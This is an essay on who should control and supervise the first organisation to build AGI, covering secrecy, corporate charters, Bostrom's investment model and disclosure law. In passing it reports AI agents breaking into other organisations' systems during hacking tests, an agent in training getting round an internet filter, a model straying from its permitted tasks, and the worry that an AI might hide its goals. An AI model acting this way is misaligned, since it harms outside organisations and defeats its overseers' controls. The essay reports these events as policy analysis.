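# Governing the Organisation That First Develops Transformative Technology: Democratic Control, Accountability and Secrecy

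## The leading project and the problem of controlling it in secret

A leading project is an organisation, public or private, that is first or nearly first to develop a strategically decisive technology. The American atomic bomb programme of the 1940s was one. Today's candidates are the companies and governments trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. AGI would be a clear case of transformative AI, which is AI capable enough to change the economy, security and politics as much as the industrial revolution did. The first organisation to have AGI would make decisions that affect everyone, such as who may use it, for what purposes and on whose orders.

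Writers on the subject ask who should make those decisions, how citizens in general could make the project serve them, and how much it may keep secret. Secrecy complicates the first two questions because nobody can supervise work they know nothing about, yet a full public account would also reach thieves and hostile states.

### Why being first might matter

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. The paper assumes that developers will know how to make an AI system pursue the goals they choose. Somebody then has to write those goals into a constitution or specification, rule on the cases it leaves unclear, and approve changes to it. Unless the project arranges otherwise, its governing board does all of this, and the board's authority extends to every later system that the AGI helps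 to build.

The next step is an intelligence explosion. AI systems do AI research, the improved systems do it better, and the cycle quickly produces superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. A big enough explosion would give the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it dominate all rivals if it chose to. Forethought's examples include automating more than 99 per cent of the economy, raising an army at great speed, disarming other powers without bloodshed, and using sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project might still give power back, for example by publishing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so that others could copy the model. But everyone else would depend on the project choosing to do so.

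Other actors could stop the project from becoming a world government if they moved in time, but how easily depends on who runs it. Forethought thinks a private company is least likely to become one, because its home government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can seize it or threaten to. No one at home has that kind of power over a government project, but foreign states could still threaten war, or withhold components that chip factories need, until they got access to the weights. A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer adversaries outside.

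The reassurance about companies depends on the home government noticing a shift in power. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, could keep its best model for use inside the company, known as internal deployment. Officials who looked only at products on sale would then notice the shift late or miss it.

There are also reasons to doubt the whole sequence. Forethought calls its list of feats speculative and its note work in progress, and it allows that bottlenecks may slow everything down while competitors catch up. JS Denain and Anson Ho, in an essay summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), argue that forecasters often predict futuristic technologies from rising AI capability alone, without seriously studying how hard the technologies are to build. This objection applies directly to the step from superintelligence to an army, because a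 project might have brilliant designs and still wait years for factories.

### How long leads have lasted

Recent history offers some reassurance about the risk of a runaway leader. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest stay at the top, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

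Followers have also stayed fairly close. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap at four months, or 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider in some dangerous fields. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the strongest open-weight model in cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models.

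A board with a seven-week lead of this kind cannot take over the world and would struggle to dominate a market. But the figures mostly cover released models, so a company could be further ahead than those models show. The figures also come from a period when human researchers did much of the work.

AI that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into a large advantage in ability. Suppose the leader's systems raise its pace of research tenfold while a rival four months behind still works at the old pace. By the time the rival reaches the point where the acceleration began, the leader has made forty months of progress by the old standard. If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, it stays four months behind in time, but the difference in ability at any given moment may be enormous. According to Forethought, the leader's advantage depends on how fast progress becomes, how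 long it continues, and how far the leader can go without outsiders such as chip makers, who could refuse to supply it. Duration matters because a follower catches up once the leader's progress levels off.

Secrecy may also lengthen a lead. Rivals can train their own models on a released model's answers, a technique known as distillation, and a leader that releases nothing denies them that help.

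### Older versions of the question

The engineer Eric Drexler raised the problem for a different technology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book described assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler warned that the first state to build them could create a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. He called whoever took the lead the "leading force" and expected a government or group of governments to control it. He invited citizens of democracies to think about its policy as if they could set it.

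Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the later book *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes a scenario in which Japan takes the lead. The Japanese hope that cheap molecular manufacturing will free them from dependence on foreign trade, food and raw materials, and investment soars. Europe, which is behind Japan but ahead of America, reacts with hostility and joins a race. The expectation of a decisive lead is enough to start the race while the machines exist only as plans.

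The political scientist Robert Dahl studied whether citizens could set such a policy. In a 1953 essay, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), he concluded that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" over atomic energy policy. He returned to the matter in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture he adapted from the book, examines the main alternative to democracy, which he called guardianship, or rule by a small elite with superior knowledge and the virtue to pursue the public good. He thought nuclear weapons offered the strongest case for guardianship, since few subjects are as complex and none has larger consequences.

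Dahl thought the case for leaving decisions to experts failed even for nuclear weapons. Some of these decisions are moral, such as whether deterrence is permissible and when surrender would be better than continuing a war. Expertise in missiles does not make people better at moral decisions and may dull their conscience. Experts also rely on assumptions about the world that no science has established. When American planners decided to fit several independently aimed warheads to each missile, critics relying on common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later proposed going back to single warheads.

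Dahl argued that experts lose their advantage when a choice involves both uncertain odds and a trade-off between values. He imagined two strategies for avoiding nuclear war. The first had a good chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but almost all Americans would die if war came. The second had a worse chance of avoiding war, but about a quarter of Americans would die if it came. Nobody can be trained to know which strategy is correct.

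Dahl's objection to guardianship on grounds of virtue rests on a distinction between delegating authority and surrendering it. Voters can take back authority they have delegated, but under guardianship they have given it up for good, and their only remedy is revolution. Dahl did not oppose delegation, which leaves a gap in his argument where AI is concerned, because he does not establish what a delegated project may hide. His points about experts do not settle this, since secrecy is usually defended as a way to keep information from enemies, not on the grounds that citizens lack judgement.

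Some obstacles to democracy may come from the technology and others from beliefs about strategy. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren separates the two for nuclear weapons and finds that changing the strategy affects how much they conflict with democracy but never reduces the conflict enough. Whether the conflict is as hard to reduce for AI is an open question. One familiar excuse for concentrating power in a single executive, the need to be able to launch weapons within minutes, is weaker for AI because a laboratory has no equivalent need.

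### Control, accountability and legitimacy

People who want a leading project to answer to the public may want democratic control, accountability or legitimacy. Citizens have democratic control if they can, directly or through representatives, set the project's goals and limits and stop it. The project is accountable if it must explain its conduct to someone who can obtain the facts and impose consequences. Its authority is legitimate if those subject to it have good reason to accept it.

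A project can have any one of these alone:

- **Control alone.** An elected assembly can redirect or close a project by vote, but no one at the project has to explain anything to anyone, and most of the people living under its power are foreigners with no say.
- **Accountability alone.** A weapons programme in a dictatorship answers to inspectors who read every file and can jail its managers. Its citizens have no influence over it and no good reason to accept it.
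- **Legitimacy alone.** In a sudden epidemic, a group of scientists makes and hands out a vaccine before any authority can act. People have good reason to accept their decisions, though nobody elected them or can call them to account.

The difference matters when someone offers one of the three as a substitute for another. Forethought writes that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power. That may be right, but it doesn't show that a legislature could find out what a government project was doing.

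### The chain of delegation

Few citizens could run an AI laboratory or would want to. In a democracy, they elect representatives, who pass laws and approve spending. Officials apply the laws, project leaders work under a licence, contract or command, and staff do the work, handing more and more of it to AI systems. Authority passes down this chain, and to keep it, each party needs certain facts from those below.

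| Link | What passes down | What has to come back up |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens to representatives | Votes and a mandate | What the project is for, how grave its risks are, how representatives have supervised it |
| Representatives to officials | Laws and money | Spending, incidents, what the newest systems can do |
| Officials to project leaders | Licences, contracts or orders | Test results, security breaches, plans for training and internal deployment |
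| Project leaders to staff | Tasks and access | Results, mistakes and doubts, reported without fear |
| Staff to AI systems | Training, instructions and permissions | Logs of what the systems did and evidence of why |

A failure at the bottom of the reporting chain affects every level above it. If staff do not know that a model behaves differently under test, their managers cannot report it, and even a well-informed legislature will vote on false information. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits for frontier developers, describes a problem at this lowest level. She says that as models grow more powerful, it becomes harder to understand why they do what they do.

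Control can fail just as badly at the top of the chain. Dahl cites the officer who was in charge of the "football", the locked case with the coded messages a president needs to order a nuclear strike, from the Johnson administration to Carter's. The officer wrote that in his time presidents received at most one memorandum on the contents when they took office, got no updates when the contents changed, and could not open the case. Only junior officers, aides and the head of the White House Military Office had the combination. The presidents had complete formal authority over the weapons but lacked the knowledge to use it well, and secrecy towards the Soviet Union did not require presidents to be so poorly informed.

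### What citizens need to know and rivals want to know

Some information, such as the model's weights and the details of how they are secured, is useful mainly to thieves and rivals. Publishing who owns the project and who can order it to stop helps citizens and does the project little harm. The hard cases are facts that help both citizens and adversaries. If a test shows that a new model can break into protected networks and the result is published, legislators learn that they may need to act, but foreign intelligence services also learn what is worth stealing. Disclosing that a safeguard has failed gives regulators evidence but can also help attackers.

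Developers of the web browser Firefox, for example, publish the code of some security repairs before the update reaches users, which lets outsiders examine the work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the AI model GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The same code does much less harm once users have the update, so the timing of a disclosure can matter as much as its content. But delay can also do harm, because a legislature that learns of a dangerous system after its deployment can no longer prevent that deployment.

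A project with good reason to keep something secret must still decide whether to disclose that the secret exists. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that it exists but not what it contains, and deep if they do not know that it exists. A developer that announces an unreleased model but does not publish its test results keeps a shallow secret. If it instead used the model for its own research and told no one that the model existed, the secret would be deep.

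Shallow secrecy weakens the chain of delegation but leaves it usable, because outsiders know that something is being withheld. A legislator can ask about the missing results, a court can order the developer to produce them, and voters can refuse to tolerate such secrets. Under deep secrecy, outsiders cannot do these things because they don't know there is a secret. The critics of multiple warheads could object because they knew what the government intended. Dahl's distinction between delegated and surrendered authority depends on the same kind of knowledge, since citizens cannot take back a power unless they know it exists.

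### Who leads in December 2026

In December 2026 a small group of American companies shares the lead, and none is clearly ahead. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new closed flagship models between 9 and 18 November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to AI research. Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first at its most expensive setting, though the blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models tie one setting lower. Users who voted on anonymous answers on the Arena website preferred Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in the last full week of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The highest-ranked Chinese model on that list,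 Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd.

These companies work under a voluntary accord that their chief executives signed with President Trump in September. Congress is considering stricter measures, including compulsory incident reports and independent evaluation. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

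There are five competing positions on who should build and supervise the technology. Defenders of private development would leave it to companies that bind themselves through charters, boards and public commitments. Supporters of legal oversight would also leave it to companies, but would legally require them to disclose specified facts and admit inspectors. Advocates of a national project want one government to take charge of its country's most advanced AI work and protect that work like military secrets. Others want several democracies to build and govern a project together, so that no single government can use it for its own ends. The most demanding position is that nobody should build such a system until the public has consented, and that the public should then own it.

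## The case for private companies bound by their own charters

People who would leave the leading project to private companies point out that several developers now compete and none is far ahead. They argue that competition stops any one organisation from holding too much power, and that a government would be a more dangerous owner because it already has the police and the army. These are reasons against state ownership, but they give citizens no way to direct a company. For that, defenders of private development rely on companies to bind themselves with charters, trusts and public promises.

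### Competition and fear of the state

Adam Thierer makes the economic case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes a market as a process of discovery, in which companies try rival ideas and learn which work. A government that owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and he expects markets to stagnate as a result. He also objects to "soft" nationalisation, in which the state takes shares or a cut of the profits. He cites press reports that senior Trump administration officials have held early talks about such stakes with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

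Thierer would accept broad taxes and rules that apply generally, which leaves room for part of what supporters of legal oversight want. His argument is stronger for ordinary products than for disasters. Customers who dislike a chatbot can switch to another, but switching doesn't help people hurt in an accident with a product they never bought.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds a political argument in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, leaving a ruler with less to fear from people refusing to do these jobs. Under private ownership, the company has the technology while the government has law and force, so each can block the other, which Bostrom calls a kind of dual veto. This fits Forethought's view that a company is the easiest sort of project for others to restrain. But the company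 and the government check each other only while they stay independent, and a company that quietly does what a president wants doesn't protect the public from him.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom proposes to keep AGI in companies and spread their ownership around the world. In his fullest example, which uses a single American company, the arrangement works like this:

1. The company lists its shares on a stock exchange. It may be an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, a legal form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.
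2. Private investors in any country can buy shares. So can pension funds, charities and governments, including governments that the host country regards as rivals. No single country may hold more than some high limit, perhaps 20 per cent.
3. All shares earn profits, but their voting power differs. Class A shares might carry one vote, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A, while the stronger classes might go only to citizens of countries that accept an agreement on responsible AI. Founders could receive Class C.
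4. The host government regulates the company like any other business on its soil, and promises not to take it over.

Governments would keep a good deal of power under this plan. The host government could ban a product, stop the development of more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards, and insist on vetting staff to guard against espionage. Other governments could regulate AI products sold on their territory and vote their own shares. The host would give up the power to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

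Since investors might doubt such a promise, Bostrom suggests ways to discourage anyone from breaking it. The company could place data centres in several countries, so that no government could seize all of them. It could also give a group of countries cryptographic keys for sending the American data centres a regular signal to keep running. The data centres would stop if too few countries sent the signal, so a large enough group could halt them to protect its rights, but no country could do so alone.

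He thinks the model suits short timelines, in which AGI arrives within a few years, because most of what it needs already exists. Courts enforce property rights, investors buy shares, and companies run the leading projects. A new international body would need a treaty, which he expects to take years or decades. He intends his model for the period before superintelligence and leaves open what should follow.

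Bostrom also claims that the model would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans make up about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 minus 0.042, or about 0.96. His rough estimate for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

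That comparison works better for money than for influence. Wealthier people would have more votes, and Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence. His share classes would reduce it further by letting founders outvote many small investors. If founders kept a majority of the votes, millions of foreigners could share in the profits without having any control over decisions.

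A host government that can halt a company's research until it meets safety standards can also use that power to extract favours, whatever it has promised about ownership. Another problem, according to Bostrom, is that ordinary regulation will lag behind if AI improves very fast. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on commanders' judgement. He therefore suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials working inside the company, or a permanent oversight board. Most of the democratic control in his plan would come from these additions, which share ownership does not supply.

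He does not decide whether there should be one such company or several. With several, each has less power, but a company that stops to test its safeguards may lose to a less careful rival. A single company could slow down without this risk, but everyone would then depend on its board. The companies' record shows how hard this choice is for anyone who wants both competition and self-restraint.

### OpenAI's board and the crisis of November 2023

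OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise more money, capped investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in charge. The directors' duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity, and they chose their own successors. Investors and employees could not vote them out.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave almost no details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

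The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair and found, according to OpenAI's summary, that the directors had acted within their powers, that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. According to the same summary, neither product safety nor the pace of development was a cause, so the dispute was not simply between safety and profit. But the directors learned that their legal authority gave them little control once the staff and the main investor were willing to take the work elsewhere. They chose to say very little, and might have won more support by explaining their decision.

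In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law in their states. That October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the non-profit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest.

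Under the new arrangement, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. When directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors, so the public has no vote.

The attorneys general represent the public to some extent. OpenAI must warn them before it makes significant changes to its governance, and they can go to court to protect the charity's purpose. This backing from public officials makes the company's self-imposed rules harder to abandon. Outsiders can read the terms that the attorneys general published, but those terms do not entitle them to see the safety committee's minutes or the test results it has seen.

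The arrangement is weakened by the overlap between the two boards. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but when the arrangement took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. To dismiss the whole company board, most of them would have had to dismiss themselves. The Foundation's wealth also rises with the value of the company it supervises.

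### Anthropic's Trust after the stock-market listing

Anthropic tried to avoid that conflict of interest by giving the power to elect directors to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's powers changed in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

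The listing was also the closest thing so far to a trial of Bostrom's model. Public investors could buy shares in a leading developer, and Anthropic put about 5 per cent of the company into a fund for public benefit. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

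Selling shares to the public did not give public investors control of Anthropic. They receive Class A shares with one vote each, while the seven co-founders together hold a single Class F share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A co-founder could give away 98 per cent of their own shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted.

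The Trust holds one special share, Class T, which serves mainly to elect and remove directors. In late October, four of its five seats were filled: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though there may be further rules that Anthropic has not published.

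The Trust's power depends on the board's seventh seat. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts four of the seven directors as the Trust's, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects only three outright. Shareholders elect another three, which in practice lets the founders choose them. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must agree before that director can join or leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls.

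If the trustees concluded that the chief executive was taking reckless risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to work through the board. If a majority of the seven directors had to agree, the three whom the Trust elects outright would need one more vote. If the founders' three directors backed him, the seventh would decide, and the Trust could not replace that director without the committee's consent.

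Before the listing, the Trust's position was stronger on paper. loops describes a board with four Trust directors, two directors elected by the ordinary shareholders and one elected by the preferred investors, and mentions no such consent. Even then the Trust was not using its full power, because one of its four seats was empty in early October. Its directors held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive had the right to break a tie.

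According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's staff sided with the founders in the same way, the founders could overrule the trustees.

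Outsiders learned much more about all this from Anthropic's prospectus. In early October loops had complained that neither the Trust's founding agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose a great deal, which Bostrom lists among the reasons AI developers had stayed private. But this duty exists to protect investors, and a member of the public who owns no shares has no right to sue under the prospectus. Delaware law also allows only shareholders with a large enough holding to sue over how a public benefit corporation balances interests. In a listed company, the required holding is $2 million or less.

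The founders' special share will lapse after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their joint company. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust's influence should grow as founders leave, but this may happen too late to affect the most important decisions. thezvi expects the founders to remain in charge until well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates transformative change, and thinks the trustees seem better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

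### A withdrawn promise and a costly pause

Charters determine who makes a company's decisions, and companies also make promises about what those decisions will be. Anthropic's best-known promise was in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The company promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but did not need its consent.

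In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). There is a serious argument for that condition, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But leads in this industry usually last only weeks, so a company will seldom have one large enough to pause under this policy. The competition that disperses power among companies also gives each of them a reason not to stop.

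Going public has added financial pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Only $69.8 billion of this is due within a year, and the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. It could afford to pause for some months, but a pause of several years would be harder to afford because payments would continue while its products became outdated.

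On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The prospectus is more guarded. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by Head Topics, expects the real test of the company's public purpose to come when it is expensive to honour.

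OpenAI has already incurred some of that expense. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It stopped such training for deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

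A second pause went further. On 20 September an agent in training got round an internet filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would also halt all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and that the model had not reliably kept to its permitted tasks in internal tests.

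This is the best evidence for the private position. No law obliged OpenAI to stop, and rivals were close behind, yet it gave up a flagship product. That is evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. The episode is weaker evidence that charters work, because the pauses followed failures, some of which the public learned about late, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case for the charter would be stronger if the Foundation's safety committee had ordered the halt, because a chief executive can reverse his own decision more easily than a committee's.

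### Self-policing as American policy

The federal government has mostly chosen to rely on this kind of restraint. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before public release, apparently because of the models' hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He described the approach as self-policing.

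The Accord commits each company to four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models in training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and prevents them from gaining access to systems they should not enter.
- **An internal team.** Staff check that those controls work and repair them when they do not.
- **An external auditor.** An independent firm assesses the controls.
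- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

In the chain of delegation, these layers improve what a company's own board knows. They could catch problems that staff miss or managers bury. But the reports go no further than the board, and the Accord gives legislators and regulators no right to see them. It says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

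On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

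| Measure | What it sets up | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Order of June 2026 | Government review of frontier models before public release | Officials must create the review, but developers may stay out of it |
| Accord of 29 September | Four layers of control in six companies | Nothing, since no court can enforce it |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination among agencies and a report | Nothing from companies by itself, though its members' agencies keep their existing powers |

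Those existing powers can be blunt. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser in Lawfare, the department cited a possible way round the models' safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. So the government can compel a developer even while its review of new models remains voluntary. The episode also shows that, under Bostrom's model, foreign investors could own shares in an American developer and still suddenly lose access to its best products, a risk he acknowledges.

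The Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. This could help with the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge, because if all the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others. But Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace AI development. Federal agencies can decline to bring such cases, but protecting the companies from private plaintiffs would probably take an act of Congress.

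## The case for legally required disclosure and inspection

OpenAI decided for itself when to halt its training in 2026, what to say about the halt, and when to resume. Supporters of legal oversight want the law to specify which facts a developer must disclose, who may inspect it, and when an official can order it to stop. One of their main worries is that, without such a law, a company might tell almost nobody about its most important breakthrough.

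### The argument against secret training

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 post by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out this worry in detail. He expects the first company with AGI to keep it secret for some months by default, and its leaders to try to extend that period while they use the system to automate their own research. News of AGI could cause a public backlash and push rivals to race harder, and the leaders might also fear that opponents would shut them down. He compares them with the managers of the Manhattan Project, who hid the wartime atomic bomb programme from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

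AGI would also make such a secret easier to keep, because the system would do research that once needed a large staff. Kokotajlo thinks only a few teams, the company's leadership and its security staff would know what the newest system could do. A few dozen people would check whether it was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials from the executive branch would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

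Kokotajlo expects the White House to be among the few who know about the project, even if the company's leaders have bad intentions. A president who first learned of the project from an employee might shut it down, but one who already knew would be more likely to regard the employee as a traitor. If Kokotajlo is right, a legal duty to report only to the executive branch could leave the same few people in charge.

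The post describes two ways this could end badly. The system might have goals its makers did not intend and hide them, and a small, hurried team might miss the signs. Or it might do exactly what it was told, which would give its controllers unprecedented power. Even if they wanted to hand that power back, they might hesitate for fear of standing trial over risks they had taken earlier.

Kokotajlo no longer accepts the usual defence of secrecy, that publicity helps rivals, because he expects rivals to race about as hard as they can regardless and the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

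That comparison works better for a hostile state with a large intelligence service than for another American company. A competitor without spies could learn from published test scores which line of research was working, and could use the scores to raise money. A law that bound every developer would at least make the competitor publish too, although the leading company would still reveal the most. Kokotajlo also acknowledges that some of the post's premises are guesses, including his estimate that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears.

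Kokotajlo proposes a middle course between secrecy and publishing everything. Once its models reached agreed scores, a company would publish the results of its best internal systems. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using internally. It would also publish a safety case explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise the safety case without prior approval. The model weights would stay secret. He is less sure of these measures than of the problem, and he accepts that they would let some bad actors learn things sooner.

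### Why rules about releases miss internal deployment

Safety law for most products applies when the product reaches customers, because that is when it can hurt them. But an AI model used inside the company before release can help design its successor, rewrite the company's own software, or attack someone else's network during a test.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, spends the spring using it to build a better one, and releases a weakened version of the first in September. If the law requires a report only at release, the public learns in September about a model less capable than the one used in the spring, and possibly two generations behind the company's best. If the developer releases nothing, it may never have to file a report.

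The European Union's AI Act has a gap for some models used only inside a company. Most of its duties for general-purpose models apply only if a company places the model on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. California's law also requires its main public report only when a company deploys a model, though it has a separate, weaker rule for internal use.

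One way to close the gap is to regulate the company instead of individual models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) argues that the model is a poor basis for regulation. Developers alter their models almost weekly. Many rules identified advanced models by the computing power used in initial training, so they missed a generation of reasoning models whose abilities came from later training. A rule for companies could cover their research practices, their security and every model they develop, whether for sale or for internal use.

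This would make the law more intrusive, because inspectors would examine unfinished research as well as finished products. But after the events of 2026, it is hard to argue that the danger begins at release.

### How the public learned of the 2026 incidents

Several developers' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 during tests of their hacking skills. The table uses the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The dates of the Hugging Face attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces Anthropic's cases back to April. A dash marks a date that KTVU does not give.

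| Developer and organisation entered | Date of event | Developer knew | Victims or authorities told | Made public | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, about a week before OpenAI's announcement | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three unnamed organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
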